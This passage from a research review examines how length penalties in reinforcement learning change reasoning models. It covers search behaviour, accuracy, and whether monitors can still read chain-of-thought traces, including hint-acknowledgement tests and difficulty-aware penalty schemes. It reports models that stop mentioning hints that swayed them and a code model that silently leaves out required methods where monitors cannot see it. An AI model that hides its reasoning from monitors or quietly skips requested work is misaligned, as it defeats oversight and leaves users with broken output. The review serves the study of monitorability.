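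(The rates are approximate, because the lengths for the trained models are averages over several training runs and the word counts may not be.)

Backtracking fell at a milder penalty than exploration did. The mildest penalty, α = 0.1, more than halved backtracking, while alternatives became slightly more common. Doubling α to 0.2 then removed almost three quarters of the alternatives, though answers got only about a sixth shorter. A mild penalty may mostly remove second-guessing, while a stronger one starts to remove attempts at other approaches. That doesn't explain why both rates rise again at α = 0.4. The table also has no row for α = 0. Reinforcement learning without a penalty shortened these answers by 16%, so it may also account for some of the drop in backtracking.

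In 2026, another team applied the same reward to Qwen3-4B and measured the rate directly. In correct rollouts on mathematics problems, the model wrote "wait" fewer times per token as training went on. A likely reason is that the longest correct rollout for a problem usually had more "waits" per token than the shortest, so a reward that favors the shortest also favors fewer "waits".

The habit didn't disappear everywhere. When the model had followed a hint on a multiple-choice question, the rate was about the same with and without the penalty. Among the shorter answers to these questions, the penalised model wrote "wait" more often per token.

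A model can use fewer of these words without necessarily searching less. Arora and Zanette also trained a 3-billion-parameter base model on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. In one example, the model trained with a length penalty had to make 53 from 32, 45, 76 and 54. It tried three combinations in a few short lines, and the third, 76 + 54 − 45 − 32, worked.

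The model trained without a penalty was given a different problem, which was to make 95 from 3, 71 and 72. It made about thirty attempts, several of them repeats. In one, it worked out that 71 + 72/3 is 95, but it used the result only as a step towards something else and finished with a wrong answer. These are single examples, but they show that a short trace can contain real search, and that a model can search at length without using a correct solution it finds.

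The penalty still lowered accuracy in this experiment. Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 67.5% after about 220 steps without the penalty, and at 59.7% after about 400 steps with it. Arora and Zanette tried only one set of training settings, but the result supports the Kimi Team's decision to let a model learn to reason before penalising length.

### Choosing a quicker method

Training a model to be brief can also change the method it chooses before it has written much. The team that trained Qwen3-4B gave it a text of about 2,500 tokens with one spelling mistake, "independant", and asked it to count the mistakes. The original model recited the text word by word and was right in 94 of 100 attempts. After 100 training steps with α = 0.4, accuracy fell to 84%.

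In about eight of its sixteen wrong answers, the trained model judged the text a paragraph at a time and found no mistakes. This quicker method could explain most of the increase from six wrong answers to sixteen. The model chose it at the start of the trace, which suggests that training changed how it plans, not only how it words each step.

When the team prompted the trained model to think step by step, it went back to checking each word. So the model still had the ability but no longer used it by default. This is a milder loss than forgetting how to check, but the prompt helps only users who know that the task needs the slower method.

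The evidence is weak because every attempt used the same text. A ten-point gap between two sets of 100 attempts would arise by chance about one time in 40, and the team had picked this task for close study. They also compared the trained model with the original rather than with one given the same training without the penalty, so reinforcement learning alone might have caused the change.

A test on computer code did include that control. Each task was to turn a method (a named block of code inside a class) into a separate function and return the whole revised program. The most heavily compressed model was trained for 100 steps with α = 0.4 and another 60 with α = 0.6, and the team ran each task 50 times. The model's accuracy fell sharply on two of the tasks. It wrote the new function correctly and started to copy out the class, but often stopped where the old method had been and left out all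 the methods that came after it.

None of those missing methods needed changes. When the team reordered the code so that a later method did need one, the model's performance recovered completely. They conclude that the model still does the essential part of the task and skips only the copying. That reading is generous, because the instructions asked for the full program, and a developer who replaced the old file with the new one would lose working code.

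Other behavior changed less. On 2,500 requests involving fraud or deception, the penalized versions of three small models gave more flat refusals, by roughly 3 to 8 percentage points, and fewer refusals with an explanation. On 100 ordinary requests from real users, a language model compared answers from Qwen3-4B trained with and without the penalty and found little difference in invented facts, confusion, tone or amount of information.

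### Does a short trace still show what drove the answer?

In the two coding tasks, a language model that read the traces couldn't tell that the finished program would be missing methods. This is a problem of monitorability, which OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behavior, such as whether the model cheated on a test or relied on a hint. The monitor is usually another language model.

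OpenAI built 13 evaluations of this kind. Some change the model's situation and check whether the monitor can identify why the model's behavior changed. Others check whether the monitor can identify the steps the model took on a problem with few possible solutions, or predict a measurable property of the output. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasoned at length could perform as well as a larger one that reasoned briefly and be easier to monitor, but it needed more computing power.

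These comparisons vary how much a model reasons when it answers, how much reinforcement learning it has had, and its size, but none varies a length penalty. Training a model to be brief could have a different effect from using a low reasoning setting, because training also changes what the model writes in the space it has.

In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues found that monitorability held up on average over two large reinforcement learning runs. But on tasks that the models could do with little reasoning, such as science questions with a hint that gave away the answer, traces got shorter during training and monitorability fell.

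Experiments with length penalties mostly use hints. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question twice and add a remark the second time, for example that a Stanford professor believes the answer is D. If the model switches to D, the remark probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the trace shows that influence.

Arora and Zanette did this with 5,000 exam questions. They searched the traces behind switched answers for words such as "Stanford" and "Professor", and found them in 62.2% of the original model's traces. After training for brevity, the share was 58.3% at α = 0.05, 48.0% at α = 0.1 and 51.5% at α = 0.4. It was 30.1% for a conventional model without long reasoning. Shortening seems to have made the model mention the hint less often, though still more often than the conventional model.

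The Qwen3-4B team got similar figures when they repeated this test. They then had another language model judge the traces, counting a trace as open only if it gave the hint as a reason for the answer. By that standard, openness rose as the penalty got stronger in Qwen3-4B, an 8-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA, and the models Arora and Zanette had trained.

Evidence from two other papers is mixed. Little (2026), in *Length Penalties Make Chain-of-Thought Less Monitorable*, reports that detection of biasing hints fell from 69% to 49% on Qwen3-14B. MacDermott and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Under Pressure*, found no consistent effect from length penalties once they controlled for accuracy. Without that control, a penalty that lowers accuracy could seem to make the model less open, because a monitor can misread a trace just because the model made a mistake in it.

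Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, tested a much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, and didn't use hints. They trained it on science questions with a length penalty. A language model gave each trace two ratings from 0 to 4, one for coverage, meaning whether the trace contains all the reasoning needed to reach the output, and one for how easily a person could understand it. The score is the square root of the product of the two ratings.

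| Test | Original model | After 100 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 3.794 | 3.617 | 3.480 |
| AIME | 3.869 | 3.734 | 3.628 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions in many subjects) | 3.958 | 3.910 | 3.872 |

The score fell on all three tests, including the two that weren't part of the training. The losses were small on a scale of 4, but they grew as training continued.

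### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each test counts. In an invented example, 100 answers switch to match a hint. Before training, 40 of the traces give the hint as a reason, 22 mention it but claim to set it aside, and 38 don't mention it. After training, the numbers are 45, 7 and 48. Openness falls from 62% to 52% if it is measured by searching for the word "professor", but rises from 40% to 45% under the stricter test, which counts only traces that give the hint as a reason.

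Something like this must have happened in Arora and Zanette's models, since the two tests gave opposite results on them. The stricter test comes closer to measuring whether the trace gives the real reason for the answer. But when a trace mentions the professor, even with a claim to ignore him, the reader at least learns that there was a hint. In the example, the number of traces with no mention of the hint rose by ten, which makes the model harder to monitor.

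Both tests also cover only the cases where the model switched its answer. If training makes a model follow hints more often, the share of traces that acknowledge the hint can rise while the number that don't rises too. For example, if switches increase from 100 to 150 and the share acknowledging the hint rises from 40% to 50%, the number that don't acknowledge it still grows from 60 to 75.

Coverage is also distinct from openness about hints. A trace that skips some algebra loses marks for coverage even if nothing improper influenced the answer, but it can still be open about relying on a hint in very few words. Brevity could therefore have both lowered GPT-OSS-120B's scores and made Qwen3-4B more open.

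The reasoning may also have moved out of the trace. In one of Arora and Zanette's examples, the model has to convert dollars into pounds and euros. It does the conversions in the trace with α = 0.2, but with α = 0.4 the trace only lists what to do ("convert each amount to the respective currency"), and the calculations appear in the answer that follows. A monitor that reads only the trace would see the plan but not the calculations, though the user can still see them.

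| Evidence | What counts as monitorable | Compared with | Amount of shortening | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and Zanette | Trace mentions the hint | Original model | 59% on MATH500 | 62.2% → 51.5% |
| Qwen3-4B experiments | Trace gives the hint as a reason | Original model and training without a penalty | Up to about 85% | Rises with the penalty |
| Anwar and colleagues | Trace is complete and easy to understand | Original model | 200 steps with a length penalty | 3.79 → 3.48 on GPQA-Diamond |
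| OpenAI | Monitor can predict the model's behavior | The same models with more or less reasoning | No length penalty | Longer traces are easier to monitor |

The team that found more openness about hints also shortened its model's responses more, so the strength of compression doesn't explain the disagreement. But Qwen3-4B was most open when its responses were of medium length, both before and after training, so even heavier compression might make the model less open by pushing responses below that length. Penalties also shorten responses by different amounts on different tasks. Arora and Zanette's strongest penalty cut answers to common-sense questions by 43% and answers on MATH500 by 59%, so a figure from mathematics may overstate how much a model's traces shrank in a test with hints.

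Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, found that the early stages of reinforcement learning can make traces easier to monitor, though this depends strongly on the training data. A penalised model's traces could therefore be easier to monitor than the original model's even if the penalty itself made them harder to monitor, so comparing the two models doesn't isolate the penalty's effect. The Qwen3-4B team reduced this problem by comparing penalties of different strengths. Arora and Zanette didn't report openness for a model trained without the penalty (α = 0), so the drop they found could come partly from reinforcement learning.

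The Qwen3-4B team also tested whether openness rose only because the trained model wrote more answers of the lengths at which the original model was already open. They took the original's rate of openness at each length and weighted it by how often the trained model wrote answers of that length. The change in answer lengths accounted for about 41% of the rise under the strongest penalty, and the team couldn't explain the rest.

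Anwar and colleagues offer a general reason to expect losses. Training keeps whatever helps the model produce a good output, which may not include the information a monitor needs. A model can follow a hint without writing it down, so a length penalty encourages it to omit the hint. But it may be unable to solve a hard problem without writing out the steps, so the penalty would be less likely to remove them. The losses that Guan and colleagues report on science questions with hints fit this account. The scores for GPT-OSS-120B fit it less well, because they fell more on AIME, where the steps should matter most, than on MMLU-Pro.

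*Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* addresses a similar puzzle about why training pressure teaches some models to obscure their reasoning while others stay legible. It proposes predicting the outcome from the properties of the reward. A length penalty makes this hard because it lowers the reward for each added word without rewarding the model for hiding anything in particular. What the model drops depends on what else the reward requires.

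### Getting the information back

Some of the lost information seems cheap to restore. After compressing GPT-OSS-120B, Anwar and colleagues trained it further to write traces that say more about its outputs. For each question x, the model writes n traces and outputs. If z is a trace and o is the output that followed it, the trace's reward is

reward = (1/|o|) × [log p(o | x, z) − log(average of p(o | x, z′) over all n traces z′)]

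where |o| is the output's length in tokens. Suppose there are two traces and the output is one token long. If the output has a probability of 0.9 after its own trace and 0.1 after the other, the average is 0.5 and the reward is log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. If the output is equally likely after both traces, the reward is 0, because the trace says nothing about which output will follow. The method also limits how far training can change the outputs that follow a given trace, so that the words in the trace keep their ordinary meaning.

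On GPQA-Diamond, this recovered 56% of the fall in the average score and kept 80% of the reduction in tokens. So the missing information took up much less space than the text that compression had removed. Recovery was weaker on AIME, where the model regained 24% of the loss and kept 73% of the reduction. The gains are small in absolute terms (about 0.18 points out of 4 on GPQA-Diamond), and they depend on one language model's ratings.

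Another option is to leave the trace short and question the model afterwards. OpenAI found that follow-up questions, such as whether the model had used a hint in a meaningful way, made models easier to monitor, especially when their original reasoning had been brief. The reasoning a model wrote before answering a follow-up question was more informative than the answer itself. When the Qwen3-4B team asked similar questions, the penalised model was more likely than the original to report using a hint that its trace had mentioned. This was still true when both models were given the same trace, written by the original model.

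Asking follow-up questions could use fewer tokens than producing a long trace for every answer, because the extra tokens are needed only when someone wants to look more closely. OpenAI describes its results as preliminary. The method also works only if people know what to ask, and a developer who hasn't noticed that part of a program is missing has no reason to ask why.

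## Can training shorten easy problems and keep the search on hard ones?

Shortening a model's traces removes waste mostly from easy problems and reduces accuracy mostly on hard ones, so it makes sense to press for brevity mainly on easy problems. CEEH and the difficulty-aware version of DLER do this by sorting problems by how often the model solves them. Other methods scale the length penalty smoothly, suspend it when accuracy drops, reward longer answers on hard problems, or let the user choose how much the model reasons.

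### Scaling the penalty by the solve rate

Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026), in *Apriel-Reasoner*, trained a 15-billion-parameter model from the software company ServiceNow on mathematics, programming, logic puzzles, instruction following and calls to software functions. They limited training responses to 16,000 tokens and penalised only the last 2,000. For a response of l tokens,

P = (14,000 − l) / 2,000 if l is above 14,000, and otherwise P = 0

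reward = correct + λP

An ordinary penalty of this kind uses λ = 1 for every response. Pardinas and colleagues kept λ = 1 for wrong or unfinished responses, but for correct ones they set λ to the problem's solve rate across eight rollouts.

Suppose two of eight attempts are correct, one in 6,000 tokens and one in 15,600, and the six wrong ones are all under 14,000. With the ordinary penalty, the long correct answer earns a reward of 0.2, only 0.05 above the group's average. With λ = 0.25, it earns 0.8, which is 0.575 above the average, so training reinforces it much more strongly.

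They trained the same base model on the same data with each penalty. The table gives accuracy, with tokens per response in brackets.

| Test | Original model | Fixed penalty | Penalty scaled by solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 73.3% (16,600) | 71.7% (11,100) | 78.3% (11,300) |
| GPQA | 68.8% (10,500) | 68.9% (4,500) | 69.8% (5,800) |
| MMLU-Pro | 76.4% (3,500) | 75.6% (1,500) | 77.3% (1,900) |
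| LiveCodeBench | 61.4% (14,900) | 67.7% (7,000) | 70.8% (7,400) |

The scaled penalty did better than the fixed one on all four tests. The AIME scores average 20 attempts per problem over two training runs, so sampling noise probably doesn't explain the 6.6-point gap, though two is a small number of runs.

It's less clear that the gain came from extra room to search. Pardinas and colleagues grouped the 30 AIME problems by how often the model with the fixed penalty solved them. In each cell, the figure for the fixed penalty comes first.

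| Solve rate with the fixed penalty | Problems | Accuracy | Tokens, correct answers | Tokens, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | 6 | 10% → 22% | 21,766 → 23,259 | 22,810 → 27,590 |
| 25% to 50% | 1 | 30% → 80% | 5,499 → 6,310 | 5,355 → 7,148 |
| 50% to 75% | 4 | 60% → 88% | 15,192 → 12,320 | 18,915 → 23,401 |
| 75% or more | 19 | 96% → 94% | 6,170 → 5,818 | 14,608 → 11,958 |

The five problems in the two middle groups account for about 5.4 of the 6.6 points. On four of those five, correct answers got shorter, so the model doesn't seem to have succeeded by searching for longer. The grouping also makes the scaled penalty look better on harder problems than it is, because a problem on which the other model did badly by chance goes into a low group, and almost any second model would do better on it.

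In the hardest group, correct answers averaged over 23,000 tokens. The test allowed about 32,000 tokens, but the training limit was 16,000. Training would have cut off and penalized a search that long, so the scaled penalty can't have taught the model to search at that length. At best, it did less damage to an ability the original model already had.

This penalty also does little to shorten answers to easy problems directly. An 8,000-token answer receives no penalty, even if 500 tokens would have been enough. Some other part of the training may therefore explain why GPQA responses shrank by almost half, but there is no run without a length penalty for comparison.

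The traces give some reason to think that training can shorten reasoning without reducing search. Pardinas and colleagues had GPT-5.4 divide AIME traces into steps and label them. The trained model took about as many steps as the original, but its correct answers used roughly 35% fewer tokens per step. Steps that only repeated earlier results fell from 21.4% to 14.2% of the total, while checking, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards rose from about 11% to 17%. Because the comparison is with the original model, these changes reflect all of the training and can't be attributed to the scaled penalty alone.

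Peng and colleagues also scale the length penalty by solve rate in their method, Dynamic Decoupled Conditional Advantage (DDCA). They argue that a fixed penalty per token produces a low baseline and is too harsh on hard problems, and they designed DDCA to correct both faults. They also argue that a fixed penalty does too little to reduce padding on easy problems.

DDCA computes the advantage for correctness separately and then subtracts a length term from each correct answer:

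β × (n/N) × (σ(z) − the average σ(z) of the other correct answers)

Here n of the N rollouts are correct, β sets the strength, and σ(z) is the same measure of relative length that Arora and Zanette use. Wrong answers have no length term.

The length terms for each problem sum to zero, so they move reinforcement from long correct answers to short ones without reducing the total. Correct answers to hard problems therefore no longer lose a fifth of their reinforcement, as they did in the earlier worked example. The factor n/N also weakens the preference for short answers on hard problems. In the same example, Arora and Zanette's reward separated the short and long correct answers by 0.18 on both problems. With β = 0.3, DDCA separates them by 0.16 on the easy problem and 0.07 on the hard one.

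Peng and colleagues tested DDCA on two 1.5-billion-parameter models and compared each with a control trained using the same algorithm but no length term. The table shows how DDCA changed each model relative to its control.

| Test | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B: tokens | Accuracy | DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview: tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −37% | −0.1 points | −53% | −0.3 points |
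| MATH500 | −22% | +0.1 | −27% | −0.7 |
| AMC | −20% | +0.2 | −21% | +0.9 |
| AIME 2025 | −14% | +1.5 | −24% | −1.0 |

These are good results, since the control rules out extra training as the reason accuracy held up. Removing the factor n/N lowered accuracy on AIME 2025 from 26.5% to 21.9%, while MATH500 hardly changed. We would expect this if the factor protects hard problems, but the drop is less than one and a half problems out of 30. Even with the factor, raising β from 0.2 to 0.5 lowered AIME accuracy from 24.9% to 23.1%. None of the values of β in that test reproduced the 26.5%, so separate runs may differ by a couple of points anyway.

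Peng and colleagues also report higher pass@k than their baseline for every k up to 16 on AMC and AIME 2025. However, the baseline seems to be the original model rather than the trained control, and they sampled only 16 attempts per problem.

### Holding the penalty back

Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Shorten After Youre Right*, wanted to shorten responses during the main reinforcement learning run, which would also make training cheaper. When they applied the Kimi Team's length reward from the start, responses quickly collapsed to very short ones and accuracy became unstable. Their alternative, which they call a lazy length penalty, acts only under three conditions:

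- the answer is correct
- it is longer than the shortest correct answer to the same problem by more than a tolerance, which was 200 tokens in their logic experiment
- the accuracy of the current training batch is within 5 percentage points of the highest so far

A correct answer within the tolerance gets a bonus of 0.5. For longer correct answers, the bonus follows the Kimi formula and falls to −0.5 for the longest one.

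They trained Qwen2.5-7B on logic puzzles involving two to eight people. The model trained without a length penalty solved 79% of the test puzzles in an average of 2,632 tokens, while the model trained with the lazy penalty solved 93% in an average of 535. Averaged over all of training, responses were 40% shorter with the lazy penalty than without a penalty.

They also added the lazy penalty to three published recipes for training on mathematics. Responses during training were 33%, 11% and 21% shorter, and average accuracy over five tests changed by +0.8, −0.1 and +1.7 points. Training without a penalty first and then adding the Kimi reward gave similar results on mathematics. In the recipe with the 33% cut, for example, this two-stage method reached 46.8% accuracy with 1,678 tokens, and the lazy penalty reached 48.0% with 1,700. The main benefit of the lazy penalty on mathematics was therefore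 that training took less compute. On the logic puzzles, it also gave accuracy 11 points higher than the two-stage method.

The accuracy condition compares the model's accuracy with its own past maximum, so the penalty can apply before the model is good at the task. The condition is met in the first batch and would stay met for a model stuck at 10%. It suspends the penalty whenever accuracy drops, which happened often early in the logic run. This seems to help, since responses got shorter but accuracy fell when Yuan and colleagues loosened the condition until the penalty was always on.

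However, the lazy penalty doesn't depend on how hard each problem is. Once overall accuracy is steady, a long correct answer gets the same penalty on a problem the model solves twice in eight attempts as on one it always solves. The method therefore protects exploration when training is unstable, but not search on hard problems later. The finished models also averaged at most 1,700 tokens, so their traces had less room for search than the ones DDCA shortened.

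### Rewarding longer answers on hard problems

Liang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepCompress*, first tested whether long responses find solutions that short ones miss. They took two models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, sampled 8,192 responses to each problem, and sorted the responses to each problem into 16 groups by length. Pass@1 fell as responses got longer, but pass@32 generally rose. (For the larger model on AIME 2025, the rise appeared only at a larger k, such as 64.)

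Both can be true if long responses occasionally solve problems that short ones almost never do, as in the earlier invented example of ten problems. Problem difficulty can't explain the result, because every length group contains responses to the same problems. But the longer groups used more tokens per attempt, so long responses might not do better than short ones at an equal token budget.

DeepCompress therefore rewards short answers on easy problems and long answers on hard ones. A correct answer normally earns 1 and a wrong one −1. Each correct answer also gets

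0.2 / (1 + e^(βz)), where β = the problem's solve rate − the average solve rate

and z is the response's length in standard deviations from the mean for that problem. If β is positive, shorter answers earn more. If it is negative, longer ones do.

The bonus only slightly favors longer correct answers on hard problems. Suppose the average solve rate is 50% and the model solves a problem in one attempt out of eight. A correct answer one standard deviation longer than the mean gets a bonus of 0.119, and one a standard deviation shorter gets 0.081.

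The average is a running estimate that starts at 100% and moves slowly, so almost every problem counts as hard at first. If the true average stayed at 50%, a problem the model solves 60% of the time would count as hard for about the first 160 of the 500 training steps. This gives the model time to explore before the pressure to be brief begins.

Liang and colleagues compared their models with earlier ones trained in much the same way but without such a length reward. The 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on seven mathematics tests rose from 46.0% to 48.7%, and its responses were 17% shorter. The smaller model's accuracy rose from 34.6% to 36.6%, and its responses were 58% shorter. The larger model gained most on AIME 2025, rising from 13.1% to 19.6%, while its MATH-500 score didn't change.

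Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Think Longer to Explore Deeper*, penalise the model for giving up too soon. Their method, Length-Incentivized Exploration, sets a target for each problem, equal to the length of the initial model's response plus a fixed increment. A wrong answer shorter than the target loses

(0.3 / 9,000) × (target − length)

and a correct answer has no length term. If the initial response took 3,000 tokens and the increment is 500, a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens loses about 0.08. A separate penalty applies to responses that repeat the same ten-token sequence too often.

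When every attempt at a problem fails, this rule favors the longer failures until they reach the target. The Kimi rule does the opposite.

Adding these terms to the reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average accuracy on five mathematics tests from 49.4% to 53.8%, and its AIME 2025 score from 20.5% to 26.7%. The average rose by 7.6 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter version and by 2.5 points for the 8-billion-parameter version. But the method does not shorten the reasoning on easy problems.

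### Is the added length search or filler?

Liang and colleagues also trained versions of the 7-billion-parameter model to prefer either shorter or longer answers on every problem. They tested these versions on problems that the untrained Qwen2.5-7B had failed.

| Length reward | Tokens per response | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7,180 | 11.4% |
| Always favors shorter answers | 2,520 | 9.9% |
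| Always favors longer answers | 13,575 | 11.9% |
| DeepCompress | 5,942 | 13.8% |

Always favoring longer answers nearly doubled their length but raised accuracy by only half a point, so most of the extra text did little for these problems. Some of it was useful, though, since the same version did best on the full set of tests in the comparison of training runs. Always favoring shorter answers gave the lowest accuracy here.

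DeepCompress seems to have removed more filler than reflection. On a similar set of hard problems, GPT-4o counted 2.73 reflective steps per response from the 3-billion-parameter model with the length reward and 2.45 without it, even though the responses with the reward were less than half as long.

Experiments by Wang and colleagues show that a reward for length can easily produce filler. With the length reward alone, responses grew longer and contained more distinct ten-token sequences, but a smaller share of the text was new. When they asked for 8,000 extra tokens at once, the model fell into loops. When they rewarded distinct sequences directly, it began to write random characters and irrelevant symbols.

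Their repetition penalty prevents the crudest padding, but a model can still repeat the same check in different words. For stronger evidence, they had Claude 3.7 map the structure of 40 AIME responses as a graph. The longest chain of steps grew from 13.8 to 14.75 and the average number of branches from 2.15 to 2.30, about 7% each. Backtracking rose from 103 instances to 121, but the responses were also longer, so the model may not have backtracked more often per token.

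The model probably searches a little more, and its accuracy gains suggest that some of this search is useful. Wang and colleagues report accuracy on single attempts, so it isn't known whether the model can now solve problems that the control model never would.

### When the solve rate misleads

DDCA, DeepCompress and *Apriel-Reasoner* all use the solve rate to decide how much length to allow for each problem. But the solve rate only measures how often the current model gets the right answer, and a high rate can be the result of a long search.

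In the earlier three-approach example, a model that tries each approach in turn has a 100% solve rate, so the problem looks easy. With β = 0.3, DDCA would give the longest searches an advantage of about −0.09, which makes the model less likely to try a third approach.

These rules partly correct themselves. If one of the eight attempts now stops early and fails, every correct attempt gains 0.14 for being correct, which outweighs the length term, so training reinforces the long search again. But this correction works only on problems in the training set, so nothing corrects a habit of stopping early if it spreads to new problems.

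Shortcuts are a harder case. Suppose six of eight attempts reach the right answer by guessing from a pattern, in 800 tokens, and two derive it properly in 5,000. Every attempt is correct, so a reward for correctness alone wouldn't favor either approach. With β = 0.3, DDCA gives each derivation an advantage of −0.13 and each guess +0.04. The model learns to guess, and it will fail on problems where the pattern doesn't hold. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge a related risk, that their own method will apply length pressure to answers that aren't really correct if a model can exploit the correctness check.

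Small groups also make the estimated solve rate noisy. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time, 43% of groups of eight will contain no success and 19% will contain two or more. The same problem may therefore give no length signal on one visit and a fairly strong one on the next.

The solve rate is least informative when it is zero. The methods then behave quite differently.

| Method | Effect of length when every attempt fails |
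|---|---|
| Apriel-Reasoner's scaled penalty | Failures longer than 14,000 tokens lose reward |
| DDCA | None |
| Lazy length penalty | None |
| DeepCompress | None |
| Length-Incentivized Exploration | Failures shorter than the target lose reward |

Eight failed attempts don't show how long a successful one would be. Length-Incentivized Exploration bases its target on how much the initial model wrote, which may have little to do with the length the problem requires. If the initial model gave up after 1,000 tokens on a problem that takes 20,000, an increment of 500 raises the target only to 1,500. If the model can't solve the problem at any length, the extra tokens are wasted.

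### Judging difficulty without a solve rate

After training, the model has to judge difficulty from the problem alone. Its responses are longer on harder problems, but this is weak evidence that difficulty-aware training taught it to judge difficulty. When Pardinas and colleagues trained a model with the scaled penalty, its correct answers averaged 5,818 tokens on the easiest group of AIME problems and 23,259 on the hardest. With the fixed penalty, which ignores difficulty, the averages were 6,170 and 21,766, so almost all of the difference between easy and hard problems was there without the scaling.

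The results from Peng and colleagues are even harder to reconcile with that idea. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, their plain penalty per token cut responses by 78% on GSM8K and 9% on AIME 2025, relative to the run without a penalty. DDCA cut them by 37% and 14%. The plain penalty therefore varied its cuts more with difficulty than DDCA did, but it apparently shortened responses to easy problems too much, since its GSM8K accuracy was 9 points below that of the run without a penalty. The plain penalty also used a slightly different training algorithm.

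A model may not need to judge difficulty in advance. If it works until an answer passes its own checks, hard problems will automatically take longer. This depends on how well the model can tell right answers from wrong ones, and a model that has learned to check less is more likely to stop too soon.

The earlier spelling test shows how a model can misjudge difficulty. The task looked easier than it was, and Qwen3-4B sometimes chose a quicker method and missed the mistake. A good test of this judgement would use pairs of problems that look alike but need very different amounts of search, and measure whether the model writes more on the harder one. None of the teams in this section ran such a test.

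### Letting the user choose

Another option is to let the user decide how much the model reasons. Aggarwal and Welleck's L1 lets the user specify a number of tokens in the prompt, and some developers now offer a choice of effort levels. DeepSeek released V3.2 and the longer-thinking Speciale as separate versions, but its next series has a maximum-effort mode. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models, Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters and Flash with 284 billion. With a larger thinking budget, Flash performs comparably to Pro on reasoning tasks, but it still does worse on tests of knowledge and on harder tasks that require using tools. More reasoning can apparently make up for a model's smaller size when the answer can be worked out, but it doesn't supply facts the model never learned.

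The new design also reduces the computation and memory that long traces need. At a context of one million tokens, Pro uses 27% of the computation per token that V3.2 uses, and 10% of the memory for storing earlier text. Developers therefore have less to gain by discarding search that might be useful.

How well a choice of effort works depends on whether the user can check the answers. Suppose low effort takes 3,000 tokens and solves 70% of problems, while high effort takes 12,000 and solves more. A user who can recognise a wrong answer can try low effort first and repeat only the failures, at an average cost of

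3,000 + 0.3 × 12,000 = 6,600 tokens

This costs little more than half as much as using high effort every time, and still solves every problem that high effort would have solved. But a user who can't check the answers doesn't know which 30% to repeat, and has to guess how hard each problem is before asking.

Even separate modes leave some risk to exploration. If the same network serves both, training it to be brief at low effort could change how it searches at high effort, just as brevity learned on grade-school problems affected competition problems. A developer could test this by comparing the high-effort mode with a model that had the same training but never learned a brief mode.
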